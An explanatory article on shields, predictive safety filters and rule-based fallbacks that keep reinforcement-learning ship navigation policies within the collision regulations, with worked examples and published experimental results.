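# Safety shields and rule-based fallbacks around learned ship navigation policies

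## Why put a safety layer around a learned ship navigation policy?

A learned ship navigation policy is a function, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that turns observations of a ship and its surroundings into steering and speed commands. A safety layer is any component that limits, corrects or replaces those commands before they reach the rudder and engine, and that engineers can check separately from the policy. Research groups have built such layers for ships, mostly in simulation, because training alone gives no assurance about what a policy will do in an encounter it has not met. Bad commands are also hard to correct on a ship.

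### How ships stop and turn

A ship has no brakes, so to stop it the crew normally sets the engine to full astern and waits. Guidelines of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, require a ship to stop from full speed within 15 of its own lengths, or 20 in exceptional cases, according to *How long does it take for a large ship to come to a stop?*, an explainer from Deutsche Flagge, the German flag administration. For a 350-metre container ship, 15 lengths is a little over five kilometres. Coasting to a stop takes longer. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme, describes a loaded 14,000-tonne motor ship that is still moving ahead at two or three knots about fifteen minutes after the order to stop from 14 knots. Even in a crash stop, the engine usually can't be reversed for about three minutes.

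Ships also need room to turn. The IMO standards, reproduced on the Dutch government site puc.overheid.nl, define a ship's advance as the distance it travels along its old course between the rudder order and a 90-degree change of heading. The tactical diameter is the distance it has moved sideways when its heading has changed by 180 degrees. Wärtsilä's *Manoeuvring criteria* gives the limits as 4.5 ship lengths for the advance and 5 for the tactical diameter. With ten degrees of rudder, a ship may travel up to 2.5 lengths before its heading has changed by ten degrees. At that limit, a 175-metre ship moving at 14 knots would travel about 440 metres in about a minute before its heading had changed that much.

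Most merchant ships steer with a rudder behind a propeller and cannot directly push themselves sideways at sea speed, but wind and current can push them sideways. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023) models these disturbances as a separate force added to the control forces, and estimates it from the ship's motion on the assumption that it changes slowly. Slowing down does not always help, because the rudder's force is proportional to the square of the ship's speed. At a quarter of the speed, the rudder has a sixteenth of the force, while the wind blows just as hard.

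Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* that ships need longer planning horizons than cars or aircraft because they have little ability to make quick corrections.

### Closest point of approach

Navigators therefore judge an encounter by where it is heading. The closest point of approach is the point at which two ships would be nearest to each other if both kept their present course and speed. Two numbers describe it: the distance between the ships at that point (DCPA) and the time left until they reach it (TCPA). If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own ship, and v its relative velocity, then

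TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²  and  DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|.

Suppose one's own ship steams north at 8 metres per second, about 15.5 knots. Another ship, 2,800 metres east and 4,150 metres north of it, steams west at 6 metres per second. Relative to one's own ship, the other moves 6 metres west and 8 metres south every second. The formulas give a TCPA of 500 seconds and a DCPA of 250 metres, which is less than one and a half lengths of a 175-metre ship.

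The two ships start five kilometres apart, and the bearing of the other ship shifts by only about three degrees over the first 250 seconds. A 30-degree turn to starboard (to the right) at the start would raise the DCPA to about 1,800 metres. The same turn 400 seconds later would raise it to only about 550 metres, even if the ship could change heading instantly.

Patil and colleagues use thresholds on both numbers to decide which ships their planner must avoid. Vaaler and colleagues combine the two numbers with distance, relative speed and bearing into a single index of collision risk. Both numbers are calculated as if the ships will hold a constant course and speed, so they are no longer valid once either ship manoeuvres.

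### The collision regulations

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) date from 1972 and apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters. The current text is printed in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026). The rules distinguish three types of encounter between two power-driven ships that are in sight of each other and at risk of collision.

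When two ships meet head-on, on opposite or nearly opposite courses, each must turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its own starboard side must keep out of the way and should, if it can, avoid passing ahead of the other. One's own ship is in this position in the example above. A ship is overtaking when it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side), and it must keep clear until it is well past. It remains an overtaking ship rather than a crossing one even if the bearing between the two later changes.

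The ship that must keep out of the way is called the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. The rules impose duties on both. They give neither ship a right of way, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Where can I get a copy of the Navigation Rules?* points out, although sailors often use the term. The give-way vessel must take early and substantial action. The stand-on vessel must at first keep its course and speed, because the other ship is relying on it to do so. It may manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to act, and it must do so once the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent the collision.

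Any change of course or speed should also be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar, and the rules discourage a string of small alterations. A program that changes heading by two degrees every half minute might keep a safe distance and still break this rule.

The COLREGs leave a good deal to the judgement of seamen. They give no figures for "ample time" or "readily apparent", so anyone who wants a computer to obey them has to choose the numbers. They allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and if there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, the crew must assume that it does. In fog, when ships cannot see one another, the division into give-way and stand-on vessels does not apply.

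### What training can and cannot teach

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. At each time step the policy receives an observation and returns an action, the simulator moves the ships, and a reward function scores the result. An episode ends when the ship reaches its goal, collides or runs out of time. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from each step onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ is normally a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Many ship studies use proximal policy optimisation, which clips its objective so that moving an action's probability far from its old value in a single update brings no further gain in the objective.

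Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, trained such policies for a simulated 175-metre container ship. Each policy receives 27 inputs, including the ship's speed and heading, the distance to the goal, and the distance, bearing and closing rate of traffic in four sectors around the ship. Each action combines one of seven accelerations with one of seven turning rates. The reward is 50 points for reaching the goal and minus 50 for a collision, with smaller penalties for stopping, running out of time or leaving the area. The researchers constructed 2,000 two-ship encounters, kept 30 per cent for testing, and trained each policy for three million ten-second time steps.

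One group of policies also had a reward term for the COLREGs, a penalty that depends on the other ship's distance, bearing and speed along the line between the two ships. The term reduced collisions and rule violations somewhat, but neither came near zero. In the test encounters, policies with the term collided in 2.85 per cent of episodes, against 3.13 per cent for those without it, and averaged 2.24 rule violations per episode instead of 2.65. The violation count includes every time step in which a stand-on vessel fails its duty, so one long lapse can raise it substantially.

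On 49 critical encounters from recorded traffic off the United States coast, both groups collided in 0.41 per cent of runs, or two in 490. The policies with the COLREGs term broke slightly more rules than those without it, 0.82 per episode against 0.75. The gap is probably too small to mean much, but it is hardly evidence that the rule-following learned from that term carried over to recorded traffic.

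A safety layer is useful because training maximises a policy's average score, so other rewards can outweigh the penalty for collisions. At 50 points each, collisions in 2.85 per cent of episodes lower that average by about 1.4 points per episode, while reaching the goal in four more episodes out of a hundred raises it by 2. A heavier penalty would shift the balance but still would not prohibit collisions.

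*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two further ways a reward can fail. Its designer may overlook a feature of the task and so reward unsafe behaviour. The trained policy may also meet states unlike those in training, where even a correct reward function offers no protection. The paper distinguishes methods that only encourage safety from those that give a probabilistic guarantee and those that give a hard guarantee. A reward for obeying the rules falls into the first group.

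### Four complaints in one phrase

Critics of neural networks in safety-critical roles often call them "opaque and non-deterministic". The phrase runs together four complaints that need different remedies.

One reason for a safety layer is that a learned policy may select actions at random. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and during training the algorithm samples from those probabilities so that the ship tries different actions. This sampling is unnecessary in service, where the software can always take the most probable action, so that the same observation always produces the same command.

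Another complaint is that nobody can exactly repeat the training. Training starts from random weights and presents encounters in random order, so a second run generally produces a different network. For this reason, Krasowski and Althoff trained each type of policy ten times from different random seeds and reported averages. The complaint matters to an inspector who approves one network and later receives a retrained version, but it does not mean that any single finished network behaves erratically.

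Strictly, opacity means that people cannot read a policy's behaviour from its weights. The networks in that experiment are tiny, with two layers of 64 neurons and, judging by the sizes of their inputs and outputs, roughly nine thousand weights. Even with every weight printed out, no one can tell which way the ship will turn when a ferry appears on the port bow. Patil and colleagues count this limited transparency among the obstacles to using learned policies at sea.

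The last of the four complaints, unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, is the most serious at sea. Critical encounters are so rare that a month of recorded traffic in three large areas yielded only the 49 mentioned above, so the researchers had to construct their training set. Each constructed encounter contains two ships in open water, so those policies were never trained on encounters with a third ship or a shoal.

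Running the network deterministically removes the random action selection but doesn't address the other three complaints. If a deterministic policy turns the wrong way in some encounter, it will do so every time that encounter occurs.

### Where a safety layer can intervene

Sensor data goes through several processing steps before a navigation policy uses it. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (Meyers, McCord and colleagues, 2022) describes a small autonomous boat that ran on the Charles River in Boston without any learned component. Its radar rotates once every 2.5 seconds. Software lays the echoes over a chart, deletes those that touch land, and passes the rest to a Kalman filter, which estimates each target's position and velocity from successive noisy measurements. The program then works out which COLREGs encounter applies, plans a path around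 the other boats, and sends waypoints to the steering system.

A learned policy replaces the planner in this chain. It takes the tracked targets, the ship's own motion and the goal as input and proposes a command, which a low-level controller converts into rudder angle and engine power. The safety layer works between the tracks and the controller, so its calculations also leave out any boat the radar misses.

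Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible interventions by what happens to the action:

- Masking restricts the choice in advance, so that the policy can select only from actions already verified as permitted. A layer that does this is a shield, and Krasowski and Althoff built one from COLREGs written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time.
- Projection lets the policy propose anything, then changes an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe command. This is the work of a safety filter.
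- Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and substitutes a safe action, which need not resemble it. The substitute often comes from a fallback controller, a simpler controller that engineers have checked separately.

All of these safety layers need a test that takes the current state and a proposed action and returns either "verified safe" or "not verified". The test may reject harmless actions, but it must never pass a dangerous one. This requires a model that covers everything the ship and the surrounding traffic might do. The test must also confirm that every state the action could lead to still offers a safe way onward, which is hard when a ship may need kilometres to stop.

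Nobody has to understand the network to use a safety layer, because the layer checks the command and the situation, not the network's weights. In trials on a simulated pendulum and a small drone, neither of which handles much like a ship, all three interventions kept the system safe. Replacing unsafe commands performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has the legal authority to approve it and applies the international rules that governments agree at the IMO. Classification societies, which write technical rules for ships and inspect ships and equipment against them, often do the checking for the flag state.

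## How can a shield limit a policy to manoeuvres that obey the collision regulations?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning as a way to restrict a learned policy to verified actions. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on software that monitors running programs and on the formal supervision of control software in engineering. A shield keeps the rules in a separate component, while methods that build them into training have to repeat that work when the rules change.

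### Shielding a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A program learns to open and close the inflow valve in a way that saves energy. The open valve lets in one to two litres per second, while up to one litre per second flows out. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry.

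An engineer builds the shield from a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model with a finite number of states that covers everything the real environment might do. An algorithm then treats the two as a game between the system and its environment, which the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. At each turn, the environment may produce any outcome the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the system in that region.

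For the tank, this means that the shield must not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which six litres could flow in and none flow out. That would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it could reach the limit of 100. The shield therefore acts several seconds before anything has gone wrong, while a ship's shield has to act minutes before.

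A shield can act before the policy, by masking unsafe actions, or after it, by replacing them. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that in both positions the system never violates the specification and always has at least one action left. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. Both proofs depend on the model. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won and the guarantee no longer holds.

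Software now makes shielding fairly routine for small problems. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state of a grid world, and gives the policy a mask that allows or blocks each action at each training step. A shield must remove dangerous moves as well as impossible ones, and not every mask does. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025) describes a ship-routing policy whose mask removes impossible moves. Without it, the policies kept choosing invalid actions and training failed.

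The water-tank method needs a finite list of states, but the positions, headings and speeds of two ships vary continuously. Krasowski and Althoff's shield therefore checks the available actions for the current encounter during the voyage, instead of solving a game in advance.

### Writing the COLREGs as formulas

Their method covers two power-driven ships on the open sea, with no fixed obstacles and no traffic separation schemes. It assumes that the own ship measures the other's position, heading and speed without error, and that no collision rule applies at the start.

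The researchers write the rules in temporal logic, which adds three operators to ordinary logic. "Always", written G, means that a condition holds at every future time step. "Eventually", written F, means that it holds at at least one future step. "Until", written U, joins two conditions, so A U B means that A holds at every step until B becomes true. A time window written after an operator limits the operator to the steps in that window.

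With the paper's parameter values filled in, the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is:

G( persistent_crossing ⇒ ( F[0, 130 s] crossing_manoeuvre ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_possible ) )

Under this rule, whenever a lasting crossing encounter begins, the ship must complete a crossing manoeuvre within 130 seconds, and the two ships must be off a collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins.

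Each name in the formula stands for a calculation:

- The ships are on a collision course if, within about 420 seconds, they would pass with less than two lengths of the other ship between them. The calculation also tries speeds up to one metre per second above and below the own ship's present speed.
- A crossing is a collision course on which the other ship lies between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard of the bow and points towards the own ship's left. The upper limit is the COLREGs' boundary for overtaking.
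- A crossing is persistent if it would last at least 60 seconds with both ships holding course and speed.
- A crossing manoeuvre is a turn to starboard of at least 20 degrees.

The formulas for head-on and overtaking encounters have the same structure. The stand-on rule uses "until" to forbid a stand-on ship from turning by ten degrees or more until it no longer has that role.

Most of these numbers are the researchers' choices, but writing them as parameters makes the interpretation explicit. A lawyer or a ship's officer can dispute the 20-degree figure without understanding the neural network, and an engineer can change it without rewriting the rule.

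### Rule priorities and the statechart

Several rules could apply at once, so the paper ranks them. The emergency rule comes first, because the COLREGs require a ship to act when the other ship fails to avoid a collision. The three give-way rules rank equally below it, and the stand-on rule comes last. If the other ship changes course so that the own ship must give way, that duty overrides the duty to hold course. The paper treats a further rule, on safe speed, as a fixed maximum that the simulated ship cannot exceed anyway.

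A statechart, a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them, turns this order into a procedure. The ship is always in one of six states, and the state determines what the policy may do.

| State | Condition | Actions open to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The ships are not on a collision course | All regular actions |
| Stand-on | The other ship must give way | Hold course and speed |
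| Give way, head-on | The ships meet on nearly opposite courses | Starboard turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Give way, crossing | The other ship is on the starboard side | Starboard turns that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Give way, overtaking | The own ship comes up from behind | Turns to one side, depending on the other ship's heading, that begin a verified manoeuvre |
| Emergency | The other ship could reach the own ship's path within three minutes | The emergency action only |

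Once the ship enters a give-way state, it stays in that state until the collision course has ended or an emergency begins. It cannot switch to a different give-way rule halfway through a turn just because the angles have changed.

The seven accelerations and seven turning rates make 49 regular actions, although the paper gives 49 as the total including the emergency action.

At each decision, masking removes every action outside the permitted set, and the policy chooses from the rest. In the stand-on state only one action remains, so the network's output has no effect. The mask is stricter than the formula in that state, because it rules out even a five-degree turn or a change of speed.

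### Searching for a give-way manoeuvre

When the own ship must give way, the shield searches for turns that resolve the encounter. It starts with turns that change the heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. In that time, the ship turns about 27 degrees at a turning rate of 0.012 radians per second and about 41 degrees at 0.018 radians per second.

For each starting turn, the program simulates the own ship's path and predicts the other ship's path at constant course and speed. It enlarges the other ship's outline by two ship lengths. The manoeuvre passes if the two outlines never overlap and the ships are no longer on a collision course at the end.

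If the 40-second turn is not enough, the search adds another 40-second segment. The ship may go on turning, or it may straighten out and either keep its speed or accelerate. Once it has straightened out, it must repeat the same action in every later segment. With four ways of straightening out, this restriction limits a tree five segments deep to 17 branches for each starting turn, instead of the 625 it would have with a free choice in every segment. The search stops at the first depth where a manoeuvre passes, or after 200 seconds.

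The two crossing ships in the earlier example start five kilometres apart, close at ten metres per second, and would pass within 250 metres of each other. The collision-course test becomes true after about 80 seconds, when the ships are 4,200 metres apart, and the own ship must then give way. A single 40-second turn at 0.012 radians per second raises the predicted closest distance to about 1,400 metres. This turn passes the check, so the action that begins it stays in the mask.

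The policy can still choose among the turns that pass verification, but it must carry out its chosen turn for the full 40 seconds. If the encounter is still unresolved after that, the policy can choose only among the verified continuations.

Once the ships are no longer on a collision course, all the regular actions become available again, and the policy may turn back towards its goal. If that puts the ships back on a collision course, a new encounter begins and the ship must turn again. Under the COLREGs, a give-way ship should keep checking that its action is working until the other ship is finally past and clear, but the formulas have no equivalent condition. The regulations also allow a give-way ship to slow down instead of turning, whereas every verified manoeuvre includes a turn.

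### The emergency test

The give-way search assumes that the other ship will hold its course. The COLREGs rely on the same assumption, so it is reasonable while both crews follow the rules, but a collision can happen because one crew breaks them. The emergency test therefore drops the assumption and uses set-based prediction to compute every position the other ship could reach.

The calculation treats the other ship as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.045 metres per second squared, with a maximum speed of 10 metres per second (19.4 knots). From the ship's present position and velocity, the program computes all the states this point could reach in each time interval over the next 180 seconds. It takes the positions from these states and enlarges the region they cover to include the ship's hull at every heading the ship could have by then. It then predicts the own ship's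 path at constant course and speed. If the path and the region overlap in any interval, the statechart moves to the emergency state.

With constant acceleration a, a ship's position after t seconds can differ from the constant-velocity prediction by ½at². This is 81 metres after 60 seconds, 324 metres after 120 seconds and 729 metres after 180 seconds. The speed limit reduces the 180-second figure in some directions. A ship already moving at 6 metres per second can gain only 4 more, so it can get at most about 540 metres ahead of its predicted position, though it can fall the full 729 metres behind by slowing down.

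The region grows so fast that the emergency test works only over short periods. Over the 420 seconds that the collision-course test covers, the same limits would allow a deviation of nearly four kilometres, and most ships nearby would count as emergencies. The shield therefore uses a narrow prediction over several minutes to plan give-way turns, and a wide prediction over three minutes to detect emergencies.

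The predicted region contains everything the other ship could do only if the assumed limits on its speed and acceleration are high enough. Krasowski and Althoff say that these limits must be chosen to cover the behaviour of real vessels, but the values in their experiment look too low. Many ferries and container ships can exceed the assumed maximum speed of 19.4 knots. A turning ship also accelerates sideways, at its speed multiplied by its turning rate. At 8 metres per second and 0.018 radians per second, the paper's own ship reaches 0.144 metres per second squared, more than three times the limit assumed for the other ship. A second ship of the same type could therefore leave the predicted region by turning hard.

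In an emergency, a separate controller steers the ship. It usually heads for a point behind the other ship's stern. If the two ships are approaching nearly head-on, that course would increase the danger, so the controller turns the ship by 90 degrees instead. If the other ship is coming up from astern and is still some way off, the controller accelerates for a minute, provided the set-based test confirms that this will be enough. The controller can turn and accelerate harder than the policy can in normal operation. The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than two of the own ship's lengths away.

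### What the proof covers

The proof begins with a lemma that at most one type of encounter can exist between two ships at a time, so the statechart never has to be in two states at once. The first theorem shows that the statechart follows the formalised rules in their order of priority. The second shows that a policy restricted to each state's permitted actions also complies with those rules. Neither theorem depends on the network's weights, so the result holds for any masked policy, including an untrained one.

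The theorems prove that the ship complies with the formalised rules, but they do not show that it will never collide. The emergency formula requires an emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is over, and the paper counts anything its emergency controller does as such a manoeuvre. Running the controller therefore satisfies the formula, whether or not the ship avoids the other one. Krasowski and Althoff say that they cannot verify the emergency controller. The COLREGs do not define what it means to minimise the risk of collision, and they describe no state in which a ship is safe indefinitely, so they provide no standard for verifying the controller.

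The proof also assumes that the ship always has a verified manoeuvre to choose. If the give-way search finds nothing within 200 seconds, the set of verified actions is empty. The water tank's winning region rules this out by construction, but for the ship the researchers have to tune the parameters by hand so that encounters are detected early enough. They leave a proof that the rules can always be satisfied to future work.

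The proof holds for a simple model of the own ship, in which the turning rate changes instantly and there is no wind or current. In this model, a ship moving at 8 metres per second and turning at 0.012 radians per second changes its heading by ten degrees in about 15 seconds, or 120 metres. A real ship of the same length, using ten degrees of rudder, may travel almost 440 metres before its heading changes that much and still meet the IMO standard. A verified turn could therefore start later and be wider at sea than in the model.

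### Results with the shield

The researchers trained ten policies with the shield and tested them on the same constructed and recorded encounters as the ten without it. Both groups had the same reward term for the COLREGs, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the shield.

| | Constructed, rule reward only | Constructed, trained with shield | Recorded, rule reward only | Recorded, trained with shield |
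|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 90.7% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 78.2% |
| Collided | 2.85% | 0% | 0.41% | 0% |
| Rule violations per episode | 2.24 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Average episode length | 544 s | 647 s | 550 s | 630 s |
| Time steps under emergency control | none | 6.18% | none | 2.98% |

The shielded policies did not collide or break a formalised rule during training either, while the collision rate of the others stayed at around 5 per cent throughout. This hardly matters for a policy that learns in a simulator, but it would matter a great deal for one that continued to learn at sea.

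The absence of rule violations confirms that the program works as proved. The absence of collisions is an observed result, so how much it shows depends on the number of runs. Without a shield, the policies collided about 170 times in 6,000 runs (ten policies in 600 constructed test encounters), and the difference from zero collisions with a shield is too large to be chance. The recorded encounters add little, because two collisions in 490 runs without a shield and none with one could easily be luck.

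In the constructed encounters, the other ship follows a nearly straight path at nearly constant speed and does not react to the own ship. It therefore never gives way when it should, and the emergency controller has to respond. This probably accounts for much of the 6 per cent of time steps under emergency control, and it makes the test fairly demanding when the own ship is the stand-on ship. But because the other ship never swerves towards the own ship, the experiment did not test the emergency controller against the sudden manoeuvres that set-based prediction is meant to cover.

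The shield makes the policies somewhat less efficient. On the constructed encounters, the shielded policies reached the goal 4.4 percentage points less often than those with the rule reward alone, and their episodes lasted 19 per cent longer. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the task becomes harder, because the ship often has to finish an avoidance manoeuvre before it can steer freely, and that the policy explores less during training. A shipowner would probably accept a delay of under two minutes to avoid a collision. The missed goals are harder to interpret, because an episode also ends when the ship stops, leaves the area or runs out of time, whereas a real ship would carry on to its destination. Adding the shield to policies trained without it also prevented all collisions and violations, but the drop in goals reached on the constructed encounters was far larger.

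### Later work on rule-compliant policies

Other research uses similar language for weaker methods. In *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) "constrain" a policy with the COLREGs only through risk terms in the reward and the training objective. Their method computes collision risk from the distance and time to the closest point of approach, and the risk is 1 when both are zero and falls as either grows. The reward penalises the policy for entering high-risk areas, and additional estimates of risk and reliability guide the training.

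Wang and colleagues handle more traffic than Krasowski and Althoff. One of their simulations has three moving ships and eight fixed obstacles near Zhangzi Island. The method treats two ships that are close together as a single obstacle, which reduced the search for a way around them from 88 steps to 76. During training, it avoided collisions in 91.3 per cent of cases. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the shielded policies, but a method with this failure rate does not enforce its constraint, and nothing in it blocks an unsafe action before the ship carries it out.

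Krasowski and Althoff's group has since used the formulas to improve training. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) search for encounters in which the current policy breaks a give-way rule and train the policy on them. To guide the search, they replace the yes-or-no result of each formula with a robustness value, which is positive when the ship obeys the rule and measures by how much. An optimiser varies the other ship's movements to push this value below zero. The other ship must obey the rules that apply to it, so that any violation is the policy's fault.

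A ship that meets no other ship trivially satisfies a rule of the form "if there is an encounter, manoeuvre", so the search first steers the two ships into an encounter and then tries to provoke a violation. Müller and colleagues also use a more realistic ship model, in which the turning rate takes time to build up. Their policies obeyed the rules more consistently than policies trained without the search, but no mask blocks forbidden turns, so compliance is not guaranteed. The search could be combined with a shield, because a policy that seldom chooses a forbidden turn should lose less performance when a shield restricts it, though the paper does not test this.

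The shield remains limited to two ships because the COLREGs do not specify which duty takes priority when a ship must hold its course for one vessel and turn for another. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) extends the pairwise rules to larger encounters and tests them with up to four ships, but its method is a planner and does not shield a learned policy.

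## How does a predictive safety filter correct the policy's commands?

A predictive safety filter works on continuous commands, which can take any value within the limits of the ship's engine and rudder, whereas a shield of the kind described above picks from a fixed list of actions. Each time the policy proposes a command, the filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts with it and keeps the ship within its safety constraints. If such a sequence exists, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that can start a safe sequence.

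### Backup plans

Wabersich and Zeilinger developed the method for learned controllers in general, in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). They call the safe sequence a backup plan. The system carries out only the plan's first command, and then the filter measures the state again and searches for a new plan. Every plan must end in a terminal safe set, which consists of states where a simple controller can keep the system safe from then on.

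Suppose the filter finds a 50-step plan at one moment but cannot find a new one at the next. It then searches for a 49-step plan. This search is certain to succeed because the remaining 49 steps of the old plan still lead to the terminal set. If the filter keeps failing to find full-length plans, it shortens the horizon by one step at a time until the system reaches the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

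This argument holds only if the model of the system is perfect. To allow for model errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints progressively along the plan, so that a small deviation from it does not violate the real constraints. In their simulated pendulum example, the constraints at the last of 20 steps are about 38 per cent tighter than the real ones. They prove that the system stays within its constraints at all future times with at least a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the model error stays below a bound, that some controller could steer the system back towards its plan after a disturbance, and that a plan exists at the start.

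The controller had to learn to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without going more than five degrees past the top. With the filter, it succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of experience, and never exceeded the limit. The same learning method exceeded it without the filter. The terminal set was easy to choose because a pendulum that hangs nearly straight down and moves slowly will stay there without any control. A ship in traffic has no such state, since another ship can run into it even when it has stopped.

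### The problem the filter solves on a ship

Vaaler and colleagues put a predictive safety filter around a learned policy for a simulated CyberShip II, a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. A related paper, *Modular Collision Avoidance Using Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), describes a filter that corrects commands from any controller, learned or not, on a small prototype ferry. The filter was tested in simulation with map data from Trondheim.

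The policy for the model ship sets a forward thrust between −0.2 and 2 newtons and a turning moment of up to 0.15 newton metres in either direction. The filter plans 25 seconds ahead in 50 half-second steps. In the formulas below, u is a command, u_L is the command the learned policy proposes, p is the ship's position, and ν is its forward, sideways and turning velocities. The subscript i is the step number in the plan, from 0 to N = 50.

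| Part of the problem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖²_W | Change the proposed command as little as possible |
| x₀ = measured state | Start the plan from the ship's present position, heading and velocities |
| xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) | Move from each step to the next as the equations of ship motion dictate |
| distance(pᵢ, obstacles at step i) ≥ d_safe | Stay at least 5 metres from every obstacle's hazard zone throughout the plan |
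| ν_min ≤ νᵢ ≤ ν_max | Keep all velocities within set limits |
| u_min ≤ uᵢ ≤ u_max | Ask only for thrust and turning moments that the ship can produce |
| distance(p_N, obstacles at step N) ≥ d_safe + d_f | End the plan with an additional margin d_f |
| ν_Nᵀ P ν_N ≤ 1 | End the plan with velocities from which a simple controller can keep the ship within that margin |

The matrix W in the top line sets how heavily each kind of change is penalised. Vaaler and colleagues divide each change by the full range of the command, and weight thrust a hundred times as heavily as turning. Suppose the policy proposes full thrust straight ahead towards a rock. Adding the maximum turning moment changes the turning command by half its range, for a penalty of 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. Halving the thrust changes the thrust command by 45 per cent of its range, for a penalty of about 0.21. The filter therefore turns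 the ship whenever a turn is enough, which helps the ship keep making progress.

Model predictive control, a standard method for steering ships and running industrial plants, solves a very similar problem at every time step. Its objective normally measures how far the whole planned trajectory departs from a reference path, so the controller determines how to do the task. The filter's objective depends only on the first command. The other 49 commands serve only to show that a safe continuation exists, so they can take any values that satisfy the constraints. The filter needs no information about where the ship is going, so engineers can use the same filter with a different policy.

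The filter penalizes a plan that only just keeps the 5-metre distance no more heavily than one that stays well clear. As a result, it often intervenes at the last moment, whereas the COLREGs require early action. Its constraints specify only distances and include no collision rules.

The filter detects obstacles with a simulated LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. The LiDAR sends out 180 rays with a range of 150 metres, and the filter draws a circle with a radius of 8 metres around each of the nearest detected points, up to five in each of 20 sectors. The filter also receives the position, shape and velocity of every other ship it must avoid, and represents each ship as a circle whose radius equals the ship's length. Unlike the shield, it can therefore handle islands and several ships at once.

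The solver takes less than 10 milliseconds on average, a small fraction of the half-second step. Naval architects usually convert times between a model and a full-size ship by the square root of the scale, so the 25-second horizon corresponds to about 210 seconds for the real supply ship. This is close to the 200 seconds covered by the shield's search for a give-way manoeuvre. The 5-metre distance corresponds to 350 metres at full size.

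### Why the plan needs a safe ending

A 25-second plan doesn't ensure that the ship will be safe after the plan ends. Based on the drag and thrust figures in the paper, the model ship reaches about 0.58 metres per second at full thrust and needs about 29 seconds and five metres to stop from that speed. Without a condition on the end of the plan, the filter could approve a command whose plan satisfies the distance constraint at every step but ends with the ship at full speed, five metres from a quay and heading straight for it. No command could then satisfy the constraint at the next step.

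The terminal condition prevents this if the terminal set is control-invariant, meaning that some allowed control can always keep the ship inside it. The filter can then build a new plan from the last valid one by removing the command the ship has just carried out and adding one command from the simple controller at the end. The new plan is also valid, because the old plan ended in the terminal set and the controller keeps the ship there. A valid plan at the start therefore guarantees one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

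A larger terminal set or a longer horizon lets the filter interfere less, as Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*. If the set is small, the system must be almost at its resting state within the horizon, which rules out many harmless commands.

Vaaler and colleagues adapt the procedure that Tearle and colleagues used to compute a terminal set for a miniature racing car:

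1. Choose a steady state and replace the nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones that hold close to it. If x̄ and ū are the deviations from the steady state and its command, the linear equations are x̄ₖ₊₁ = Ax̄ₖ + Būₖ.
2. Use a controller of the form ū = Kx̄, which corrects every deviation in proportion to its size.
3. Find the largest ellipsoid x̄ᵀPx̄ ≤ 1 that lies inside all the limits and that the controlled system never leaves. A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve reliably, finds K and P together.
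4. Search for a state inside the ellipsoid from which the original nonlinear system would leave it. If the search finds one, shrink the ellipsoid and repeat.

The last step matters because the ellipsoid comes from simplified equations. Tearle and colleagues ran this search from 1,000 random starting points and found no state from which the car would leave the set. This is good evidence that the car stays in the set, but it is not a proof.

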